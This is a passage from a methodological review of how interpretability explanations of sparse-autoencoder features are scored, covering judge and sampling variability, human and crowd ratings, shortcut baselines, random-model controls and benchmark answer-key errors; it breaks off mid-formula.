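Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs from two language models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, which is about fifty times as large. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one choice at a time. The four corpora were the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs had been trained), C4 web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. For each feature, they randomly drew ten passages from the 100 on which it was most active, and did this five times. They also compared two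 explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and scored each description along with three paraphrases. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

The next table gives the intraclass correlations, which here are the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
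|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues treat coefficients below 0.5 as poor and coefficients of at least 0.75 as good. Rewording a description barely changed its simulation score, with coefficients of 0.86 and 0.93. Drawing new passages reduced the coefficient to about zero, so two scores of the same feature were no more alike than scores of two different features.

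Researchers often study only the features with the best scores, so van der Ben and colleagues also measured how far the top ten changed. For simulation scores, the top-ten lists from two draws of passages shared about as few features as two lists picked at random from the 250 features would, which is 0.4 on average. The published overlap figures imply that rewording the descriptions left about seven of the features in the top ten on Pythia and nine on Apertus. Swapping the explainer on Pythia left four in the top ten by simulation score but only one by detection score, even though detection had the higher intraclass correlation. Ties may partly explain this, because with ten passages of each kind, detection scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features have the same score.

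The redrawing experiment changed the test passages as well as the description. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same sentence about algebraic equations and variable assignments after all five draws, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test passages, not changes in the descriptions, caused the instability. Researchers therefore cannot detect this instability by checking whether the descriptions are similar.

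In the paraphrase experiment, by contrast, every version of a description had the same test passages. A feature that happened to get easy passages got them all four times, so this luck counted as a stable property of the feature. The figures of 0.86 and 0.93 show that wording matters little when the test is fixed, but not that the score would hold up on a new test. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it then judged. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the coefficients on Pythia fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation and from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

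### Noisy scores and similar features

Both of the causes of a low coefficient discussed earlier, noisy scores and items that hardly differ, were at work in these experiments.

On Pythia, features had similar detection scores on redrawn passages. The scores averaged between 0.61 and 0.63, with a standard deviation across features of 0.05 to 0.06. One changed verdict out of 20 moves a score by 0.05, so the typical feature was only about one verdict away from the average. The coefficients of 0.18 and 0.07 therefore reflect small errors among features that scored almost the same. When the researchers changed the corpus on Apertus, which should disturb the scores more than a redraw does, the coefficient was higher, at 0.41. But scores also varied much more across features in that experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

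Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to chance. If a judge is almost guessing, its scores contain little that could repeat. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. That is reasonable for this set-up, but these results are weak evidence about fuzzing with a judge that can do the task.

Similarity between features does not explain the simulation results, because the average over all features also changed from draw to draw.

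| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages moved by more than 0.6 between draws, in almost the same pattern on two unrelated models. If each feature had received its own random passages, chance differences would have nearly cancelled out over some 240 Pythia features, and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. Something common to all features must therefore have changed between draws. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same ranks (say, the 3rd, 17th and 60th strongest passages) for every feature.

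The published averages, standard deviations and coefficients imply that removing this common shift would raise the coefficient only from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. A feature's score would still vary between draws with a standard deviation of at least 0.25, which is large for a correlation, whichever features are tested. Errors of this size are expected when a correlation is calculated over only ten to twenty passages. If the remaining errors are independent, reaching a coefficient of 0.75 would require averaging over about 20 draws on Pythia and 70 on Apertus. Testing each feature on more passages would probably work better.

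The corpus results are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on different text. One Pythia feature got descriptions about bacteria and disease on three of the corpora and about computer viruses on code, and its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. That looks like one broad concept, infection, in two settings. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. But changing the corpus always changes the passages too, and new passages alone reduced the simulation coefficient to zero. The experiment therefore can't separate a real difference between corpora from the effect of new passages.

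A feature's description can also change between corpora while its score stays similar. The explainer described one Apertus feature as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. A researcher who used only one corpus would have published one of these four descriptions with a respectable score.

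### Whether the choices outweigh the SAE

Many papers use explanation scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the variance due to the four choices with the variance due to the type of SAE, using three types on each model. They split the variance much as Anand did, but without interaction terms. The table gives the percentages they attribute to each source, for Pythia and then Apertus. (Their prose gives a few different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in simulation on Pythia.)

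| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of passages | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Type of SAE | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

In the table, the four choices together account for more of the variance than the type of SAE does, for every score on both models, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. A feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so the last row, for the type of SAE, can only reflect differences between averages. The other rows apparently also include changes in individual features, since the corpus accounts for 60% of the variance even though the average detection score on Pythia hardly differed between corpora (0.66 to 0.69). The percentages also add up to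 about 100 without any share for the features themselves.

The type of SAE matters more if only averages are compared. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three types, about as widely as across the four corpora (0.57 to 0.71) and more widely than across paraphrases (0.63 to 0.67). On Apertus, one type averaged 0.700 on detection and another 0.619. Based on the published standard deviations, that difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is medium to large on Van der Ben and colleagues' own scale, although they describe all the differences between types on Apertus as small.

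The evidence against comparing individual features is therefore stronger than the evidence against comparing SAEs. Over a few hundred features, random errors in individual scores mostly average out. Shifts that affect every feature remain, but they largely cancel if the same study scores both SAEs with the same corpus, passages and models. They do not cancel when a reader compares scores from two papers, so the warning by van der Ben and colleagues holds in that case. They recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting an intraclass correlation or the overlap of the top features. Reporting the typical change in a feature's score as well would show whether a low coefficient came from noise or from features with similar scores. Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer in each of two models, with a single judge, and do not claim that their result holds for all SAEs.

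### Human ratings of features

Human ratings also need to be repeatable, but the early work could not show whether they were. In the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one co-author did all the blind scoring, so we can't tell from it how far a second person would have agreed.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, removed the written description, so there is no explainer or wording to choose. Their rater sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A feature counts as interpretable if people can find the intruder reliably, whether or not they can say what the other four passages have in common.

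Paulo and Belrose did the human task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, with the passages highlighted to show where the feature was active. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 then did the same task with 50 sets of passages per feature. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores but were usually lower.

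That figure is high for such a short human test. The raters saw 10 to 20 sets for most features, and with 15 sets a score of 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. This noise did not obscure the ranking because the features' scores ranged from near chance to near perfect. The same noise would have produced a much lower correlation among features as similar as those in the detection experiment above. The result supports using an LLM judge to rank features on this task, at least as a substitute for these two raters. Both work on SAEs professionally, and people without that experience might find different features interpretable.

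### Crowds, rare concepts and cost

Larger human studies usually rely on paid online workers, who make more mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured the mistakes workers made when evaluating descriptions of neurons in image-recognition models. Earlier studies had asked workers whether a description fitted the images that activated a neuron most. To test whether it fitted the neuron's behaviour on all images, Oikarinen and colleagues asked workers to mark which images contained the described concept, then correlated the marks with the neuron's activations.

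Nine workers labelled each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard" to estimate the error rate. They disagreed with the dataset's own labels 13% of the time. At that rate, wrong marks for a rare concept would far outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of screening transcripts for cheating. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard and workers err equally often on images with and without one, fewer than 1% of the images they mark as lizards would show one. Having three workers label every image for one neuron and one description would also cost about $600.

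Random sampling would be cheaper but would usually miss the concept. A random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none of the 50 lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contained the concept. They then favoured images that seemed likely to contribute a lot to the correlation, based on this estimate and the neuron's activation. To correct for the uneven selection, they weighted each image by p/q, where p is its probability under random sampling and q is the probability they used. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked therefore counts a tenth as much.

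The second remedy was to combine the workers' answers with Bayes' rule. If each worker errs with probability η and the errors are independent,

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes answers − no answers).

With η = 0.13, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 6.7. If the concept is present in 1% of images, two "yes" answers out of two raise the probability to only 31%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. A majority vote would have accepted the image in both cases. SigLIP can also supply a separate prior for each image. If that prior is 50%, two "yes" answers are nearly conclusive.

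Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that importance sampling cut the study's cost about 30-fold and the Bayesian method cut it a further 5-fold, which brought the cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the later published version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report smaller reductions of about 13-fold and 3-fold, or 40-fold in total, which is still enough to make such studies affordable.

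The cheaper method makes the human evaluation depend partly on machine judgement. In the 2025 version, the best descriptions came from a method that itself uses SigLIP. When the researchers used a SigLIP prior, this method beat the runner-up by 0.238 to 0.186 on one of the two image models. With the same 1% prior for every image, it still led, by 0.151 to 0.123, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016. The SigLIP prior therefore nearly doubled the lead. An independent image model would have been a safer source for the prior.

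### What forty features can show

Most papers that use an LLM judge for features check it against people on a much smaller scale. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output and how the two are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the descriptions, rated the connection from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Two researchers rated 40 of the features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and they agreed with its pass decisions on 38 and 37 of the 40 features.

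Comparing a judge with a researcher on 40 features can rule out a useless judge, but it can't establish a precise error rate. If the true agreement rate were 70%, agreement on 38 of the 40 features would be extremely unlikely. However, the 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 40 runs from 83% to 99%, so the judge might differ from the researcher on anywhere from one feature in a hundred to one in six. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take about 200 features.

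The number of failures matters even more. If 32 of the 40 features should have passed, a judge that wrongly passed half of the other eight would still agree with the researchers on 90% of features. Including more failures in the sample and reporting the judge's accuracy on them separately would reveal this.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a match rate of 97.3% between human raters and its judge, GPT-5-mini, but a correlation of only 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes/no verdicts, and the judge and the humans said "yes" about equally often, these figures imply that one answer made up about 95% of the verdicts. Jin and colleagues used the judge to show that their new way of training SAEs does not make features less interpretable. The rare verdicts matter most for that purpose, because a decline in interpretability would show up as more failures.

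### Changing the judge

Jin and colleagues also rescored their features with GPT-5. Within each type of SAE, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the ratings in their 250-feature experiment, using the same evidence and rules. It agreed with DeepSeek on 87.1% of pass decisions about output descriptions and 80.4% of those about the connection. These rates are lower than those between DeepSeek and the two researchers on the 40-feature sample.

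Agreement of 80.4% does not show how much the published pass rate depends on the judge. The two judges' pass rates would be the same if their disagreements were evenly balanced, but would differ by almost 20 percentage points if one judge passed every case they disagreed on. Readers therefore need both judges' pass rates as well as their agreement.

Measured rates of chain-of-thought faithfulness can depend just as heavily on the judge. A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is faithful if it reveals what actually determined the answer. In one common test, researchers plant a hint in a question, select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and have a classifier decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Classifiers can read the same reasoning correctly and still disagree because they use different definitions of acknowledgement. Suppose model A credits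 the hint with its answer in 30% of cases and mentions it only in passing in another 25%, while for model B the figures are 40% and 5%. A classifier that accepts any mention would rate A faithful in 55% of cases and B in 45%. A classifier that requires the reasoning to credit the hint would report 30% and 40%, reversing the ranking.

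## Whether explanation scores measure understanding

An explanation score could be repeatable without showing that anyone understands the feature. If a judge scores 0.9 with the right description and also 0.9 with another feature's description, the score is not evidence for either description. If features of an untrained model also score 0.9, the score is not evidence that the trained model learned anything. To interpret a score, researchers need to know what score they would have got without the description, or without a trained model.

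### Scoring without the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for rules that could pass the standard tests while ignoring the description. Chen analysed 1,001 runs of fuzzing tests, which show the judge passages with marked tokens. The runs were stored on Neuronpedia and covered 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The LLM judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.838, while a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached 0.979.

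The rule works because of how the software builds the items. It cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is at the centre in 91.3% of these passages. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the centre token. Inactive passages have no peak, so the software picks positions with a random number generator. But it restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places on every inactive passage for a given feature, and almost never on the centre. The software also marks more tokens on inactive passages, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 on active ones. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, but using it requires knowing how many marks the inactive passages carry, which a judge could learn only by comparing items.

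A smaller set of newer runs, on the model Gemma 2 2B, uses longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere. The centre rule no longer works on these passages, but the counting rule still does.

| Balanced accuracy | LLM judges | Centre rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (1,001 runs) | 0.838 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 2B (27 runs) | 0.794 | 0.552 | 0.981 |

There is a simple upper bound on what any rule that uses only the marks can score. Suppose a rule answers "yes" to some set A of mark patterns. If P₊(A) is the share of active passages with such a pattern and P₋(A) is the share of inactive ones, then

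balanced accuracy = ½ [P₊(A) + 1 − P₋(A)] = ½ [1 + P₊(A) − P₋(A)]

No such rule can score above ½(1 + TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible value of P₊(A) − P₋(A). The centre rule's score of 0.979 corresponds to a difference of about 96 percentage points. If the software drew the marks for inactive passages from the same distribution as those for active ones, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test that uses it.

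Neuronpedia does not record which tokens the software marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code and infer which version had run. A wrong guess about the seed would affect only the marked positions on inactive passages, but the centre rule depends on those positions. If they were random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule does not depend on the seed, so a wrong guess would not change the main finding.

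The LLM judges do not seem to have followed the centre rule. For 50 features, Chen examined the few items on which the rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three judges. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five inactive passages with a marked one. They may have used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on features where the counting rule did better (rank correlations of about 0.3).

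Simulation scores, which correlate predicted with actual activations, have a different weakness. OpenAI's 2023 test set for neurons mixes the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones, and lists the five strongest first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five passages and none in the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see this order and could not have used it. But the result shows that a predictor can do well by knowing which passages are active, without knowing which tokens. Chen separates the two abilities with the formula

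r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, r_b is the correlation between passage averages, and η² and η̂² are the shares of variance between passages in the real and predicted activations, respectively. A predictor that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most η, which averaged 0.288 on OpenAI's set.

Chen also built passages without the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from web text at random offsets. The best rule that always predicts activity at one position scored 0.015 on these passages. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Within-passage predictions contributed 0.285 of the 0.331. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions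 and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models did use the descriptions.

Jev's scores were higher on the passages stored by Neuronpedia, averaging 0.478 for the same 49 features, but they ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). A test Chen planned in advance did not show that the position cue had reordered the features. However, the two sets of passages also differ in length and in their share of active passages, and Chen did not check whether the test could detect a partial reordering. The evidence therefore gives more reason to doubt the level of these scores than their ranking of the features.

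The shortcuts are more dangerous when researchers train a judge on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 features, and the model scored 0.526 on passages from new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of that. On the natural passages, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

### Untrained models

A description can fit a feature that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on untrained versions of the same models. For some versions, they replaced all the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance. For others, they randomised everything except the embeddings (the vectors that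 represent each token at the model's input). They also used Pythia as it was before its first training step. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged descriptions for 100 features per SAE.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. The control scored near chance. The test can therefore distinguish some structure from none, but it often can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Trained and untrained scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained from random models with a single layer.

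Untrained models can score well because random weights still process a given token similarly each time, so an SAE can find features for single words. One feature of an untrained Pythia was active on the word "papers", and its description correctly identified that word, so it should score well. Other descriptions made such features seem more abstract than they were. A feature in another random version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

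Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. This increase would be expected if later layers respond to meaning more than to particular words. The trained models also had features that were active on many different tokens and still got good scores. The average score did not show this difference between trained and random models.

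The result is compatible with the claim that a description predicts when a feature is active, since that may be just as true of a feature in a random network. But it undermines the use of a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they recommend routinely reporting a random baseline.

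### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these results as one case of a wider problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment by Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested each small volume of the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

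The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations but not every false finding from probes, because a random network's activations can still reflect which words a review contains, and "awful" is informative whatever the weights are. In such cases the probe's accuracy is well above chance but no better than it would be on a random network.

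The paper proposes comparing each finding with the same analysis of an altered system. Researchers might randomise all the weights, randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Each alteration tests a different alternative explanation. If the result for the real model exceeds the results for all B altered versions, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

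*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, a simplified model e that answers questions about the network. The error of the explanation is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the error measure D. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. If several tie for the lowest, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

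The rival labels for the "legal language" feature in the first section are an example. If they all fit the passages, neither those passages nor thousands more of the same type can identify the right label. Even someone who believes the feature has one true meaning needs passages that fit some labels but not others, because otherwise the evidence doesn't favour that meaning over its rivals.

The framework does not apply to exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Researchers who use it can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, though they would have to report the choice. It gives no general method for telling when the questions are varied enough to leave only one explanation, and the paper leaves that problem to future research. The comparison with altered networks is useful without the rest of the framework.

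### Descriptions that are too broad

Unrepresentative passages were a problem before SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different concepts in different datasets. The Apertus feature in the previous section, which had four descriptions from four corpora, is a recent example.

Even on a single corpus, the standard detection test can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on divorce judgments, which make up 0.1% of passages, but its description is "legal language", which fits 2%. The feature is then active on only one in twenty of the passages that fit the description. The description's expected score is still 0.99, because it fits every active passage and only 1.9% of the inactive ones. With ten randomly chosen inactive passages, it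 would get a perfect score 83% of the time.

Researchers can test a metric for this weakness by giving it labels they know are wrong and checking whether the score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues published sanity checks for explanation metrics in 2025. In the example above, replacing "divorce judgments" with "legal language" would lower the detection score only from 1 to 0.99, so the metric would fail such a check.

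In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features miss text they should respond to. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use a description of the feature, so a badly worded description can't cause a low value.

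In a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on five or fewer of ten new passages, and 23 were active on two or fewer. Some of the 82 may be due to chance, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would be active on five or fewer about 15% of the time. Chance probably doesn't explain most of the 23, because such a feature would be active on two or fewer only about once in 600 tries.

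To check whether the new passages were simply poor imitations, human annotators compared them with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated.

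Low sensitivity matters most for features that people want to use as detectors. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it is active on only some of them, studying it shows how the model handles those requests, not harmful requests in general. One known cause is that a general feature can be inactive where a more specific one is active, so that a feature for mathematics misses algebra. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger.

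The rate of 6% (82 in 1,347) cannot be generalised to all features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. In SAEs of this size, these exclusions removed 79% of features. The researchers suspect this favoured simpler features, so the rate among the excluded features could be higher.

### Prediction instead of impression

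People's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to its quality. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers' predictions with nearly 1,000 participants. The participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In one test, they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with an explanation, and they were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

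In an earlier experiment, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*) asked 796 online workers which of two models would predict Airbnb listing prices more accurately. The workers saw bar charts of how much each model relied on features such as the number of bedrooms. Some charts came from two kinds of simple linear model, ridge and lasso, some came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among a model's inputs, and some were random, as a placebo. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two versions of the data, one with only numerical features (dense) and one with additional features that were often empty (sparse).

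| Data | Random | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
| Sparse | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Both | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

On the sparse data, SHAP's 69.5% is 9 percentage points better than the placebo of random charts, and ridge is 13 points worse. Without the placebo, SHAP would seem to have an advantage of almost 20 points over guessing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that workers given random charts picked the model with the lower displayed error, against their instructions. That strategy would be right on five of the ten dense items and six of the ten sparse ones, close to the observed 49.5% and 60.2%. With only ten items, the differences between methods may not hold for other listings, but the experiment shows that 50% was the wrong baseline.

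A similar problem affects tests of whether people understand the features of image models. Earlier experiments showed participants images that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which contain little information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to about 50%, but it was 60.0% for the ResNet-50 model and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could rule out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples.

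In the original experiments, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves about 23 and 26 points, which reverses their order. This correction is rough, and someone who knows what a feature does not respond to still understands something about it. Even so, a three-point difference between models means little if their baselines differ by six.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating wrong answers. Participants study the images that activate a feature most strongly, with heatmaps that show where it is active. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words, and software measures how well the description fits the images and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

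Among 377 participants, the median click score was 86 out of 100 for a standard image classifier and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. The newer models were therefore harder to interpret, although they generally performed better on other tasks. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. Six models are too few to measure the correlation between confidence and click scores precisely, but the DINOv2 result shows that confidence ratings can't replace the click test.

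The click score also has an imperfect baseline. Colin and colleagues give 0.5 to a click on a point with the heatmap's average value and treat this as chance. Under their formula, random clicks would average 0.75 − p/2, where p is the share of the image with below-average values. That equals 0.5 only when p is one half. For a feature active in one small region, p might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on compact features, which makes it more notable that models with compact features had the higher scores. Giving some participants another feature's images would provide a better baseline, since it would show how well people score by clicking on the most prominent object.

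### Scores and usefulness

Some researchers care more about whether a feature is useful, for example for steering, than about whether its description is right. To steer a model, they add a feature's direction to its activations while it writes, to make the text express the feature's concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and measured both their interpretability and how well they steered the models. An LLM judge gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

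The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If one ignores ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Among SAEs with about the same number of active features per token, the average correlation was only 0.17, and its interval included zero. Part of the overall association may therefore reflect how sparse the SAEs were.

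Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which roughly doubled the steering scores. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. They used the interpretability score of the whole SAE, not the scores of the selected features. An SAE that already steers well also has less room for percentage improvement. Since the more interpretable SAEs started out somewhat better, this would lower the correlation even if they still steered better afterwards. A correlation with the final steering scores would be a more direct test. The first result is more secure, and it supports using interpretability scores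 as a weak guide to steering but not as a substitute for testing it.

### The case for coarse comparison

Researchers can reasonably defend still using explanation scores. Chen's shuffling experiment shows that the scores depend on the descriptions, and the scores fall to near chance when a model's input has no consistent structure. Most of the high-scoring features that Tian and colleagues tested were also active on most of the new text. Heap and colleagues, whose result is perhaps the most damaging, still call the metrics "useful but insufficient proxies". Benchmarks such as SAEBench use them alongside other measures, including how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations and how useful its features are for other tasks.

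This defence works for comparisons between SAEs scored on the same items, if the differences are large and the baselines accompany the scores. It does not justify reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a description is right. It also does not show that a feature reflects the mechanism a researcher has in mind. The best test of that is a model in which someone has planted the mechanism.

The baseline also has to match the claim. Suppose explanation scores average 0.80 for the features of a trained model, 0.78 for those of a copy with random weights, and 0.50 when the descriptions are shuffled. A researcher could attribute 0.30 of the score to the descriptions, but only 0.02 to training.

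## Judging whether an AI system completed a task

A mathematical answer can be checked against an answer key and a program can be run against tests, which makes a completed task look easier to judge than the description of a feature. But people have to write the keys and tests, and audits in 2026 found errors in a large share of those behind some of the most widely quoted scores. Where there is no key or test, a human expert or an LLM judge has to decide.

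### Answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The prompt also asks for the reasoning, but only the answer counts toward the score. The score therefore depends on the stored answers being correct.

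In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review, then released a second version in June. The table combines the counts in its changelog with the sizes of the two versions.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
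|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% may include problems with faulty wording as well as problems with wrong answers. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 affected problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 affected problems in the easier tiers. Research-level problems may be harder to repair because fewer people can work out the right answer.

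A wrong key usually lowers scores. Suppose a share e of the stored answers are wrong, and no model happens to give the same wrong answer. A model that truly solves a share a of the problems, with equal success on those with right and wrong keys, then scores

observed score = a × (1 − e)

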